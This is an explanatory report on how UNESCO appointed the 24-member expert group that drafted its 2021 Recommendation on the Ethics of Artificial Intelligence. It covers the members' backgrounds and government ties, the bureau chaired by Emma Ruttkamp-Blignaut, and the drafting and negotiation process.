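# The UNESCO expert group on AI ethics: its 24 members and its chair, Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut

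## How UNESCO appointed the 24 experts

In March 2020, Audrey Azoulay, Director-General of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), appointed 24 people to the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG). The group elected as its chair Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Sources from 2020 to 2024 print her surname as Ruttkamp-Bloem. The group wrote the first draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first global standard on the subject, which UNESCO's then 193 member states adopted in November 2021.

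Governments revised the experts' draft in 2021, so the choice of experts had some influence on the text that 193 states adopted. Official records show who chose the experts and what mix of people UNESCO wanted, but they contain much less detail about how particular people came to be considered.

### The mandate to draft a Recommendation

UNESCO's highest governing body is the General Conference, in which all member states sit. It sets international standards mainly through conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority and no ratification. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the working document that the experts received in April 2020, quotes the official definition of a recommendation: the General Conference "formulates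 principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them at home, by legislation or otherwise, in line with their own constitutional practice.

An invitation does not legally oblige states to comply. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) described the adopted text as one that states can apply on a "voluntary" basis. Under the Constitution and rules in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), each state must still put a new recommendation before its competent national authorities within a year and later report to UNESCO on what it has done. According to the working document, states were expected to report about every four years.

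During the 2021 negotiations, Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), a large majority of states refused, partly because the text was non-binding and so already left each country's legislation intact.

UNESCO's General Conference can consider a proposal for a new standard only if a preliminary study accompanies it and the Executive Board, a smaller body of elected member states, has examined it at least 90 days before the session. The study on AI came from COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a standing advisory body of 18 experts that dates from 1998. COMEST had published a report on robotics ethics in 2017, and its *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2019.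 *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), a UNESCO release in UP' Magazine, announced that the study recommended a standard-setting instrument and would go to the Executive Board that April.

COMEST identified the central ethical issues in UNESCO's fields as those concerning culture, education, scientific knowledge and communication. It wanted separate attention for peace, sustainability, gender equality and the specific challenges facing Africa. It also identified twelve generic principles, including explainability and accountability, that a recommendation could include. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, COMEST argued for a new instrument because no global instrument yet covered all the fields that guide the development and application of AI.

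The General Conference agreed at its 40th session in November 2019. In 40 C/Resolution 37, it called an instrument on AI ethics "timely and relevant", chose the form of a recommendation and asked the Director-General to submit a draft to the 41st session in 2021. This was the fastest schedule the ordinary rules allowed, because the Conference cannot vote on a text until the ordinary session after the one that commissioned it. States must also receive a preliminary report at least fourteen months before that vote, in this case by September 2020. Azoulay therefore had about ten months to produce a first draft, and she named the experts between three and four months into that period.

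UNESCO's standing rules make the Director-General responsible for the preliminary report and allow her to attach a first draft. They do not specify who writes the draft, so she was not required to use an expert group. According to the working document, she set up the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) to advise on preparing the text.

### What the records show about the selection

UNESCO (2020) announced the appointments on 11 March 2020. The announcement, carried by IEN Europe, described women and men "from diverse cultural backgrounds and all geographical regions", among them leading scientists and professionals who knew both the technology and its ethics. Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* reports that the appointments were for 24 months. Counting from March 2020, they would have ended a few months after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on 24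 November 2021.

A fuller account came from Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO official who presented the draft in November 2020 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. Feinholz told the audience that the Director-General had appointed the 24 experts in their individual capacities, with gender balance and a wide spread of disciplines. She added that UNESCO had also looked at whether people had experience with the private sector or civil society. Her remarks survive in live captions, Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020), which the organisers warn may contain errors. On the main points they fit the other records. The rapporteur's report of June 2021 likewise has 24 independent experts, and it adds that UNESCO sought geographical balance across all its regions. (UNESCO sorts its member states into six regional groups, which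 it uses to balance elected and appointed bodies.)

The considerations UNESCO named were geography, gender, discipline and sector, but it mostly named them when describing the finished group. A balanced group is decent evidence that someone aimed for balance. It doesn't show what minimum qualifications a candidate needed, whether each region had a fixed number of seats, or what happened when two aims conflicted.

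Notices about individual members are consistent with the official records. The robotics engineering society IEEE RAS reported in *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group* that Azoulay had invited Prestes, a professor in Brazil, to join. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022) credits her with appointing its director, Yi Zeng, and India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel focusing on Ethics* does the same for Gill. None of the three mentions a government or institution that put the member forward, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because such notices are meant to celebrate an appointment and would have little reason to include who suggested it.

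### What "individual capacity" means

UNESCO's regulations, in the 1996 manual, divide all its meetings into two kinds. In "representative" meetings, the main participants stand for states or organisations. In the others, they serve in an individual capacity, which means they speak and vote for themselves. The second kind includes expert committees, which UNESCO sets up ad hoc for advice on a particular matter. Each member has one vote, and the committee's findings go to the Director-General, who decides how to use them. The 2020 group closely resembles a committee of this type, although the records consulted do not state its formal category.

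Under the working document, the experts were to decide the content and structure of the draft, and the member states were to decide the final text.

The text was negotiated in April and June 2021 at a meeting of technical and legal experts whom governments had nominated. They spoke for those governments, unlike the members of the expert group, who had no national position to represent. About 300 participants represented 102 member states. In a meeting of this kind, each government has one vote, however many people it sends. Delegates also put national positions on the record. Japan, for instance, remarked that legal personality for AI should remain open to discussion, and Russia reserved its position on ethical impact assessments.

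Members who served in an individual capacity could still have close ties to government. Golestan (Sally) Radwan, one of the 24, was also an adviser to the Egyptian minister responsible for AI and took part in the African Union's working group on AI. At the same session where Feinholz spoke, Radwan said the African working group had discussed points that might form a common African stance, which then fed into the UNESCO discussions. She called this process experimental and informal, and thought more of it would help because negotiators might then have to reconcile six regional voices instead of 193 national ones. None of this breaks the rule on individual capacity, which establishes on whose behalf a member formally acted, but outsiders can infer little from that rule about whose views the member brought to the group.

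### Nominations, and how later bodies chose their members

The records consulted contain no call for candidates, list of nominees or written profile for the 2020 group, so they do not show how the names reached Azoulay. Governments may have been involved. UNESCO's regulations for expert committees allow the Director-General to consult governments or National Commissions (the bodies that link each country to UNESCO) before appointing anyone, to ask them for names, or to choose without consulting them. The public statement that the Director-General had appointed the experts is consistent with any of these routes.

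UNESCO has since put one such route in writing, though nothing comparable has turned up for the 2020 appointments. In January 2026, as it prepared to revise its 1997 recommendation on the status of higher-education teaching staff, UNESCO (2026) asked the presidents of its electoral groups, the same six groups of countries, for three nominees each. The Director-General would appoint one person per group and pick six more directly, for a committee of twelve. Nominees should have expertise in the field, experience in drafting policy or standards, knowledge of intergovernmental processes, and English or French. The letter also repeats the rule that members do not represent their governments, however they are chosen.

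In November 2023 the General Conference commissioned a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. Azoulay again assembled an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 members, the body that most resembles the 2020 group. UNESCO's *First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group* calls them "geographically and gender balanced", and UNESCO (2024) listed their fields, which ranged from neuroscience and psychology to AI and bioethics. UNESCO's *Composition of the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) for the Recommendation* gives the group's membership. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* reported that this recommendation was also adopted, in November 2025. For both groups, outsiders could see who the members were and judge the balance for themselves, but UNESCO did not disclose any other candidates it may have considered.

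The United Nations used a different process to choose the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will publish annual assessments of the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. Anyone with suitable expertise could apply. FCT's *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from Portugal's science funding agency, gave a web form, an address for CVs and a deadline of 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 candidates applied, according to the Secretary-General's statement in United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. WashU's *Ottley appointed to UN panel on artificial intelligence*, a university notice about one of the appointees, lists the three bodies that reviewed the candidates as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's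 digital office and UNESCO.

The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026, the date given in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Eight days later the General Assembly appointed all of them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had asked for the recorded vote.

This procedure made public disagreements that a Director-General's appointment would probably have kept private. According to the meeting summary, United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the US delegate objected to the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's delegate objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. United Nations' *Panel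 Members*, which gives a country and short biography for each of the 40 members, lists the Russian member as a managing director at Sberbank. The summary's reference to a Russian nomination suggests that governments backed some candidates even though the call was open.

The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding its support from the other 39, and it abstained. The 40 were chosen from 2,600 candidates, though that figure alone does not show why they were selected.

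The UN's member states voted on who would serve, whereas UNESCO's had no vote on the 24 experts but a great deal of control over their text. Forty-eight of UNESCO's member states sent written comments on the first draft, and in June 2021 delegates worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Because governments could revise the text this heavily, the closed appointment matters less than it would for a panel that publishes its own findings, but it is still unclear who suggested the experts.

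## Who the members were: regions, gender and disciplines

The records consulted name 15 of the 24 experts. For ten of them, biographies and notices from employers, governments and international bodies give a country, a post and a discipline. The other five are Constanza Gomez Mont, Robert Kroplewski, Irena Nesterova, Julie Owono Assevini and Peter-Paul Verbeek.

The ten are not a random sample, because people who sit on many international bodies have more biographies online. Some of what the ten have in common may therefore only reflect who is easy to find.

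| Member | Country | UNESCO regional group | Post in 2020 | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut, chair (Ruttkamp-Bloem in the sources) | South Africa | Africa | Professor, University of Pretoria | Philosophy |
| Sang Wook Yi | South Korea | Asia and the Pacific | Professor, Hanyang University | Philosophy |
| Fatima Roumate | Morocco | Arab States | University professor; president of the International Institute of Scientific Research, Marrakech | International law |
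| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Saudi Arabia | Arab States | Assistant professor, King Saud University | Computer science and law |
| Edson Prestes | Brazil | Latin America and the Caribbean | Professor, Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul | Robotics |
| Yi Zeng | China | Asia and the Pacific | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences (from a later biography) | Brain-inspired AI |
| Maxim Fedorov | Russia | Eastern Europe | Vice president for AI and mathematical modelling, Skoltech | Computational science |
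| Osamu Sudo | Japan | Asia and the Pacific | Professor, University of Tokyo, until March 2020 | Economics and informatics |
| Golestan (Sally) Radwan | Egypt | Arab States | AI adviser to the minister of communications and information technology | Computer science |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | India | Asia and the Pacific | Project director, International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative, Geneva | Diplomacy; trained as an engineer |

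### Four experts from each region?

The group's chair is quoted as welcoming the presence of "four experts from each region in Africa" in *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, one of several interviews with members by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology-assessment institute that observed the process. The quotation cannot be literally right, because the African Union divides the continent into five regions. Four experts from each would make 20 Africans, but at least seven of the 24 members came from elsewhere.

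She may have meant four experts from Africa, or four from each of UNESCO's six regional groups. The second reading matches the total of 24, but that does not confirm it. Of the ten documented members, four are from Asia and the Pacific, three from the Arab States, and one each from Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe. These numbers are compatible with four experts per group, but also with many unequal splits, such as two groups with five experts, two with four and two with three. A fifth member from Asia and the Pacific would rule out equal shares.

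Four members per regional group is a reasonable guess for 2020, but UNESCO's official wording doesn't confirm it. UNESCO wrote of geographical balance across all its regions and gave no numbers. India Education Diary and North Africa Post's *Moroccan Fatima Roumate Joins UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Experts Group* also use the phrase "all geographical regions", but both repeat a sentence from UNESCO's announcement, so they add no independent evidence. UNESCO can also balance a committee without dividing it equally, as with its 2026 committee on higher-education teachers, where only half the seats were tied to regional groups.

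UNESCO's regional groups do not follow continental boundaries. Egypt and Morocco belong to the Arab States group, so three of the ten documented members came from the African continent but only one from the Africa group. None of the ten came from Western Europe or North America, but this gap is due to incomplete documentation, since UNESCO drew members from every region.

### Women and men

Dafna Feinholz described the group as gender-balanced. Four of the ten members in the table are women (Al-Abdulkarim, Radwan, Roumate and the chair), and so are three of the other five named members (Gomez Mont, Nesterova and Owono Assevini), for a total of seven women among 15. The remaining nine members are unaccounted for, so the full group could have had anywhere from seven to 16 women, which is consistent with UNESCO's claim but doesn't confirm it.

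Any gender balance probably didn't hold within each region. All three documented members from the Arab States were women, and all four from Asia and the Pacific were men. If each region had four experts, Asia and the Pacific had no women.

### What each background offered a drafter

The two philosophers had different interests. The chair led the AI ethics research group at South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, according to IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020), and has also worked on autonomous weapons and the structure of scientific theories. Yi worried about engineers who treat social problems as optimisation problems. In Rathenau Instituut's *Greatest benefit of AI is the human-machine collaboration* (2020), he described a Korean government research project on teenage delinquency, whose results were never put into practice. The researchers fed an AI system data on how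 teenagers ate, slept, exercised and spent their time. One proposed answer was to minimise the hours teenagers were awake after midnight, because the engineers had assumed that staying up late leads to delinquency. Yi objected that this assumption was a hypothesis that needed proper social research.

A philosopher can help drafters by pointing out that someone has to choose what a system optimises and that the choice is partly political. But a mix of disciplines doesn't guarantee that each one shapes the text, and Yi did not think this point about choice had much influence on the group. He said the other 23 experts recognised the problem of engineers' technical mindset, but none saw broadening it as a real priority.

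Roumate is a professor of international law at Mohammed V University in Rabat, according to her GISWatch author profile, *Fatima Roumate*. Al-Abdulkarim received a doctorate in AI and law from the University of Liverpool in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Latifa AlAbdulkarim*. She also spent a year doing research at a law firm in Liverpool, according to Saudipedia's *Latifa Mohammed al-Abdulkarim*.

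Lawyers can tell a drafter which words governments will resist. UNESCO recorded that some states in the 2021 negotiations wanted the text to recognise only rights already listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delegates eventually stopped calling access to information and being informed about algorithmic processing rights, but they continued to call privacy a right. The records consulted do not show which expert wrote the original wording, or whether the lawyers in the group had anticipated the objection.

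The largest group of members works in computing and robotics, including Prestes, Zeng, Fedorov, Radwan and Al-Abdulkarim. Sudo moved into informatics from economics, in which he holds a doctorate. Tokyo Foundation's *須藤 修* also lists a research post at the telecommunications company NTT in the late 1990s. Radwan had also worked in industry, as director of AI products at the digital health company Babylon Health.

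People who build systems can say what a rule would mean in practice. Under the draft, transparency might require sharing code or datasets where serious threats to human rights were foreseen. Singapore protested in 2021 that the provision did not specify who would receive them and could therefore endanger privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. A programmer is well placed to judge how serious that risk is. Technical knowledge was less help in the dispute over whether AI systems are technological or "socio-technological", a term that also covers the people and institutions around the machine. Governments settled it by deleting the word "technical" and writing only "AI systems".

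Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 2016 to 2018, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and then ran the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. Radwan had experience of negotiations from working in a ministry. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*, she complained that international texts tend to start strong and get watered down until they mean very little.

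Her remedy was a readiness assessment, which the experts included so that a state could endorse the whole Recommendation while accepting that parts of it were not yet relevant at home. She compared Finland, where training one per cent of the population in AI means teaching 55,000 people, with Egypt, where it means teaching about a million, perhaps 40 per cent of whom cannot read. Someone who has planned such a programme is more likely to notice that the same sentence can require very different work from two governments.

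Civil society is barely represented among the ten. Roumate comes closest, through her institute and her writing for GISWatch, a civil-society publication on the information society. Drafters with a campaigning background can report how people experience systems they neither bought nor designed. According to Feinholz, UNESCO did consider such experience, so the shortage may well reflect which biographies are available.

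### Experts with government posts

UNESCO called all 24 experts "independent", but at least two of the ten had government roles during the drafting. Radwan led the development of Egypt's AI strategy as a minister's adviser. *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, a biography from UNEP, the UN agency she later joined, describes her as "an expert and delegate of Egypt" to four organisations, including UNESCO. This could refer to her seat on the expert group, to other work for Egypt at UNESCO, or to both. Zeng's own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, includes a governance committee at China's Ministry of Science and Technology from 2019. He also became a consulting expert for China's National Commission for UNESCO in 2020.

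Fedorov's appointment fits least well with the idea that members served in an individual capacity. On 4 March 2020, a week before UNESCO announced the group, Skoltech (2020), his institute near Moscow, reported that he would "represent the Russian professional community" in it. The same notice described a new AI committee at Russia's National Commission for UNESCO as the "mouthpiece" of Russian experts. The committee, headed by Skoltech's president, had held its founding meeting at the Foreign Ministry. A later Skoltech notice used the language of representation again, a few lines after calling the 24 "independent experts". Formally, Fedorov spoke only for himself. His employer evidently saw the appointment differently, though that doesn't show how he behaved in the meetings.

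Roumate helped to write the draft Recommendation as an independent expert. Her GISWatch profile also lists her as a member of Morocco's delegation to the later intergovernmental negotiations on the text. Morocco therefore had a delegate who knew why the experts had chosen particular words. There is no record of whether she defended those words or helped to change them.

Others had worked with governments earlier. Gill had spent years as an ambassador, and Al-Abdulkarim had been an AI consultant at the Saudi communications ministry in 2018 and 2019. Yi had advised South Korea's science ministry and held a senior role at a state technology-assessment institute. The biographies of Prestes and the chair mention no government post. There is little evidence about Sudo. *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告案の現状* (2021), a paper by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), says only that he took part "from Japan".

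None of this is evidence that any member took instructions. But even without instructions, a minister's adviser would find it awkward to support a text that the minister disliked. Government ties probably also made some members useful to UNESCO, because these members knew what a ministry could carry out.

Later negotiations also limited what any one expert could secure. Radwan told the Rathenau Instituut that "we insisted" on including sovereignty over data and AI systems in some of the policy actions. When governments took over the text, Japan asked for the references to data sovereignty to be deleted, and Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland made similar arguments. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the UNESCO secretariat then proposed a compromise that took account of developing countries such as Brazil. The term "data sovereignty" was removed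 and "data protection" remained. Nothing links the deleted wording to Radwan personally, but the episode suggests that a position an expert shared with her government could enter the draft and still be dropped once other governments objected.

### Seats on other AI bodies

Several members already met one another, or one another's colleagues, elsewhere. Both philosophers sat on COMEST, whose preliminary study had recommended the new instrument. The expert group's chair began her term there in 2020, after COMEST published the study. The University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* presented her work on the Recommendation as a continuation of that study.

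Sudo and Radwan belonged to the network of AI experts at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had adopted AI principles in 2019. Sudo had also served on the OECD's earlier AI expert group, and in June 2020 he joined a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. Zeng had been on a World Health Organization group on AI ethics in health since 2019. Al-Abdulkarim had contributed to AI work at the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, and joined a World Economic Forum council on AI in 2020.

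These connections helped a group that had to produce its first version in weeks, because members knew what other organisations had already agreed and could avoid contradicting it by accident. But some of the 24 seats therefore went to people who already had a say in international AI policy, so the group's wide geographic spread is a weaker guide to how many newcomers it included.

Four of the ten (Al-Abdulkarim, Gill, Zeng and the expert group's chair) later joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General set up in 2023 with 39 members. By then the chair was also leading COMEST, Gill was the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and Al-Abdulkarim sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council. The UNESCO appointment may have helped them get there, though Gill and Zeng, at least, were already well established on international bodies when they received it.

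## The bureau and the conduct of the drafting

The 24 experts elected six of their members as a bureau, the officers who run a committee's business. According to UNESCO, they voted online and chose Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut (listed as Ruttkamp-Bloem) as chair and Sang Wook Yi as rapporteur. The four vice-chairs were Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek.

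UNESCO gives no date for the vote that made Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut chair. On 24 April 2020 the University of Pretoria described her only as a member of the expert group, and on 30 June Engineering News reported that she had been elected. The university is unlikely to have left out her election, so the group probably voted between those dates, when its first version was well under way or already finished.

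### The officers' regions

UNESCO's list of officers does not give their countries, but other sources do for most of them. The governments' 2021 negotiating meeting had a bureau with the same six posts, and UNESCO names the countries for that bureau.

| UNESCO regional group | Expert group's bureau, 2020 | Governments' bureau, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | The chair, South Africa | Namibia (rapporteur) |
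| Arab States | Radwan, Egypt | Kuwait (chair) |
| Asia and the Pacific | Yi (rapporteur), South Korea | Bangladesh |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Gomez Mont (probable) | Mexico |
| Western Europe and North America | Verbeek, Netherlands | Spain |
| Eastern Europe | Nesterova (inferred only from the pattern) | Slovenia |

Gomez Mont's place in the table is based on her work. She founded C Minds, an organisation concerned with technology and society, and develops policies with governments "mainly in Latin America", according to the World Economic Forum's *Constanza Gomez-Mont*. The records consulted give no country for Nesterova. But the 2021 bureau had one officer from each regional group, and the four experts whose countries are clear all came from different groups, so one officer per group is the most likely arrangement for 2020 too.

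The bureau also had close links to COMEST, whose study had led to the Recommendation. Verbeek had chaired the commission and the drafting of the study, and Yi had been a member since 2018, according to the conference biography *Sangwook Yi*.

### The chair's duties and her earlier career

The chair of a committee like this one runs its meetings and judges when members have reached agreement, while the rapporteur is responsible for the written report. In the well-documented 2021 negotiations, the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, proposed which kinds of amendment delegates would discuss and declined to take up an Iranian one that had missed the deadline. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, reported what the delegates had decided and which states objected. No such report has turned up for the expert group's meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how its chair handled disagreements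 or what Yi wrote.

UNESCO's working document, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), gave the chair and bureau one explicit power, to agree with UNESCO on the dates of the late-summer meeting. UNESCO's secretariat handled documents, translation and practical arrangements. The chair told Engineering News that the bureau's most important objective was to find efficient ways to include every member's expertise, so that the content would be "as rich and balanced as possible". That objective sounds more like coordinating than writing, though she also led one of the working groups that produced the text.

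She headed the philosophy department at Pretoria, according to the Rathenau Instituut. Her AI ethics group belonged to a network of nine research groups at six South African universities. Her research covered fairness and transparency in the use of data, "artificial" morality in machines, and the effects of social robots on human contact. She also worked in the philosophy of science, on the role of machine learning in discovering and justifying scientific claims. She already sat on the African Union's High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies when she was elected, and in 2020 she had begun a four-year term on COMEST as its only South African member.

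### The meeting planned for the Netherlands

At one point Verbeek expected to chair the first drafting meeting. In *The ethics of AI and Ubuntu*, an abstract for a conference on Africa, van Norren and Verbeek wrote that Verbeek would chair the first working group of experts when it met at the Rathenau Instituut in August 2020. Van Norren was well placed to know of such a plan, having, by the account in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2023), coordinated UNESCO affairs in the Netherlands from 2016 to 2020.

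The pandemic and the election made this plan obsolete. The experts began work online in March, and Verbeek became a vice-chair. The working paper that followed the abstract, *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (van Norren, 2020), omits the Dutch meeting from the summary and refers instead to consultations already in progress. The abstract does not make clear whether Verbeek would have chaired the whole group or only the Dutch meeting, and there is no sign that he stood against the eventual chair.

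### Six weeks of online work

From the end of March to the beginning of May 2020, the experts worked in groups coordinated by Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini, Radwan, Verbeek, Yi Zeng and the chair. Three of the coordinators were also officers, so nine of the 24 members held one or both roles. UNESCO does not state which group wrote which part of the text.

The experts could start from the working document, which Japan's government helped fund. In it, UNESCO proposed a three-layer structure: foundational values, principles that spell them out, and policy actions that put the principles into practice. UNESCO suggested three values (human rights, leaving no one behind, and environmental protection) and attached an outline of the finished text. It also advised the group not to try to settle the definition of AI.

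The group could have decided otherwise, but it largely followed this advice. In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May, the experts kept the three layers and all three suggested values, added others such as human dignity, and declined to give a single definition of AI. UNESCO's staff therefore probably had considerable influence on the form of the text, and the chair had less than her title might suggest.

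Governments were also involved before the first version was complete. More than 40 observers from member states, the UN and other intergovernmental bodies attended the online discussions of 20 to 24 April and sent written comments. The Rathenau Instituut, as a national observer, could also comment on the substance.

### More than 50,000 comments

UNESCO opened the first version to consultation from the end of June to the beginning of August. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the public online consultation drew more than 800 responses. More than 500 people took part in regional and subregional meetings, and about 500 more in workshops run by partner organisations. In all, the consultation produced more than 50,000 comments.

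That is a lot of comments from fewer than about two thousand responses and participants. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told the Internet Governance Forum that all the comments came from the online consultation. If she was right, the average online response contained about 60 comments, which is possible if people commented paragraph by paragraph.

The experts began reviewing the feedback in mid-August and had to finish revising by early September. If they had split the comments equally, each expert would have had more than 2,000 to review in about three weeks. Someone, most likely the secretariat, must have sorted or summarised them first, but UNESCO's published accounts do not explain how. The number of comments shows that many people had a chance to object, but it is poor evidence of how much any one objection counted.

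### The UN agencies' comments

The UN's agencies commented as a group. Their High-level Committee on Programmes had planned to discuss AI ethics at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in April but cancelled the meeting because of the pandemic, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). The committee met online on 29 July instead. Thirty-seven UN entities attended and agreed to send their collective comments to the expert group's chair, according to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*. UNESCO led the group of 12 UN entities and offices that drafted these comments, even though they were addressed to its own expert group.

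The comments were published as the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), dated 26 August, five days before the experts met to revise the draft. The agencies wanted a narrower scope, specific objectives, a shorter list of values and fewer policy actions. They also wanted more about children, migrants, labour rights and economic inequality, and a bolder call for an international legal framework. It would be hard to do all of this at once. The agencies also asked what governments should do when principles conflict, for instance when reducing bias requires larger datasets and protecting privacy requires smaller ones.

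The experts revised the text online from 31 August to 4 September. More than 100 observers registered from 43 member states, intergovernmental bodies and, this time, non-governmental organisations. The daily sessions ran from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., according to UNESCO's *Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020). The group finished its first draft on 7 September.

Some of the changes match what the agencies had requested. The experts added a list of five objectives, cited the UN's two main human rights covenants in the preamble and cut the number of values to four. On scope they did the opposite of what the agencies had requested, extending their description of an AI system's life cycle to include trade, financing and termination. The agencies may not have caused the matching changes, since others could easily have made the same requests among the 50,000 comments.

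### What passed to governments

The expert group's control of the text ended with the first draft. UNESCO sent that draft to member states in September 2020 and asked for written comments by 31 December. The secretariat incorporated the comments in January and February 2021. UNESCO sent the revised text to governments in March, according to its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021), so delegates started from the secretariat's version.

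The first week of negotiations, in April, covered only a small part of the text, so governments held 12 more days of consultations between 1 and 18 June, before the final week of formal talks. These consultations involved 130 experts from 70 countries. Al Mulla's bureau now ran the discussion, but only the full meeting of states could make decisions.

By 2021 the expert group's chair, who had a say in the draft the experts sent to governments, could only advise on what governments did with it. When some delegates worried that a paragraph in the preamble would allow ethical values to replace or shape existing law, particularly human rights law, she explained the paragraph's intention and assured them that nobody meant to replace law. According to UNESCO, the delegates still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. The rapporteur's final report mentions her only in this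 exchange.

Some other members also stayed involved. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance credits Zeng with contributing to the later process, and Fatima Roumate joined Morocco's delegation. The states adopted the Recommendation that November. UNESCO's account of the process dates the adoption to the 24th, but the title page of its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the 23rd.

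### Radwan on wording that everyone can accept

In November 2020, while governments could still send written comments, Radwan told the Internet Governance Forum that the drafters' main difficulty was finding wording general enough for every country to accept, yet specific enough for a government to act on. She called these requirements "mutually exclusive" and said this was why such texts end up too vague to use.

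She said part of the problem is that countries have different resources. A government with a limited education budget would have to decide whether to take money from basic schooling to teach people about AI, and some states lack the legal framework that a recommendation might rely on. Countries also disagree about values. Some want safety nets for workers whose jobs are at risk, while more market-minded countries may answer that these stifle innovation.

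"Mutually exclusive" is probably too strong. With their readiness assessment, the experts tried to satisfy both requirements by keeping the common text general and working out the details country by country. The 2021 negotiations only partly confirmed her fear of dilution. Governments removed several long lists and, at Russia's request, added that states would apply the text "on a voluntary basis". But they kept the provision on sharing code or datasets despite Singapore's concerns, and they rejected several other amendments to avoid weakening the text.

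Radwan also hoped that prior agreement within regions would leave six positions to reconcile instead of 193, but the Arab League's working group on AI had not yet started. The rapporteur's report mostly names individual states and shows little sign of regional positions. That could be because states asked for their own objections to be recorded, while an agreed regional position might have gone unmentioned. Still, when two states recorded the same concern, they came from different regional groups: Russia and Iran on whistle-blowers, the United Kingdom and Singapore on privacy, and Poland and Morocco on constitutions.

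## What Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut has said about AI ethics and inclusive drafting

While Radwan worried about finding wording that every government could accept, Emma Ruttkamp-Blignaut (Ruttkamp-Bloem in the sources) has talked more about whose ideas the drafters started from. In June 2020, she described the bureau's main task as reflecting every member's contribution. She also told Engineering News that, although the subject was not new, she thought no global instrument existed yet because AI disrupts many sectors at once and countries differ greatly in how ready they are for it.

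Her fullest account of the drafting is an undated interview with the Rathenau Instituut. She mentions a value that "was first called 'living in harmony'". The experts changed that name in their September 2020 revision, so she probably gave the interview between then and the Recommendation's adoption in November 2021.

### Guidelines from the Global North

In that interview the chair said that earlier ethical guidelines for AI had all come from the Global North, with perhaps one African representative at most, and that drafters sometimes brought in the African perspective as "some kind of token". She thought the expert group was different. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, counts six Africans among the 24, which supports her view, at least in number. That count would fit four members from UNESCO's Africa group plus Radwan of Egypt and Fatima Roumate of Morocco. Yilma otherwise criticises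 the approach she favours, but also supports her on the earlier guidelines, noting that none of the recent comprehensive surveys of AI ethics initiatives identified one from Africa.

She also complained about who bears the burdens of AI. She told the Rathenau Instituut that self-driving car companies use people in West Africa to label traffic data, in sweatshop-like conditions and for almost no pay, to build a technology those people will never have access to. Her other example was a digital doctor app introduced in Tanzania with data only from the Global North, which took almost two years to become useful.

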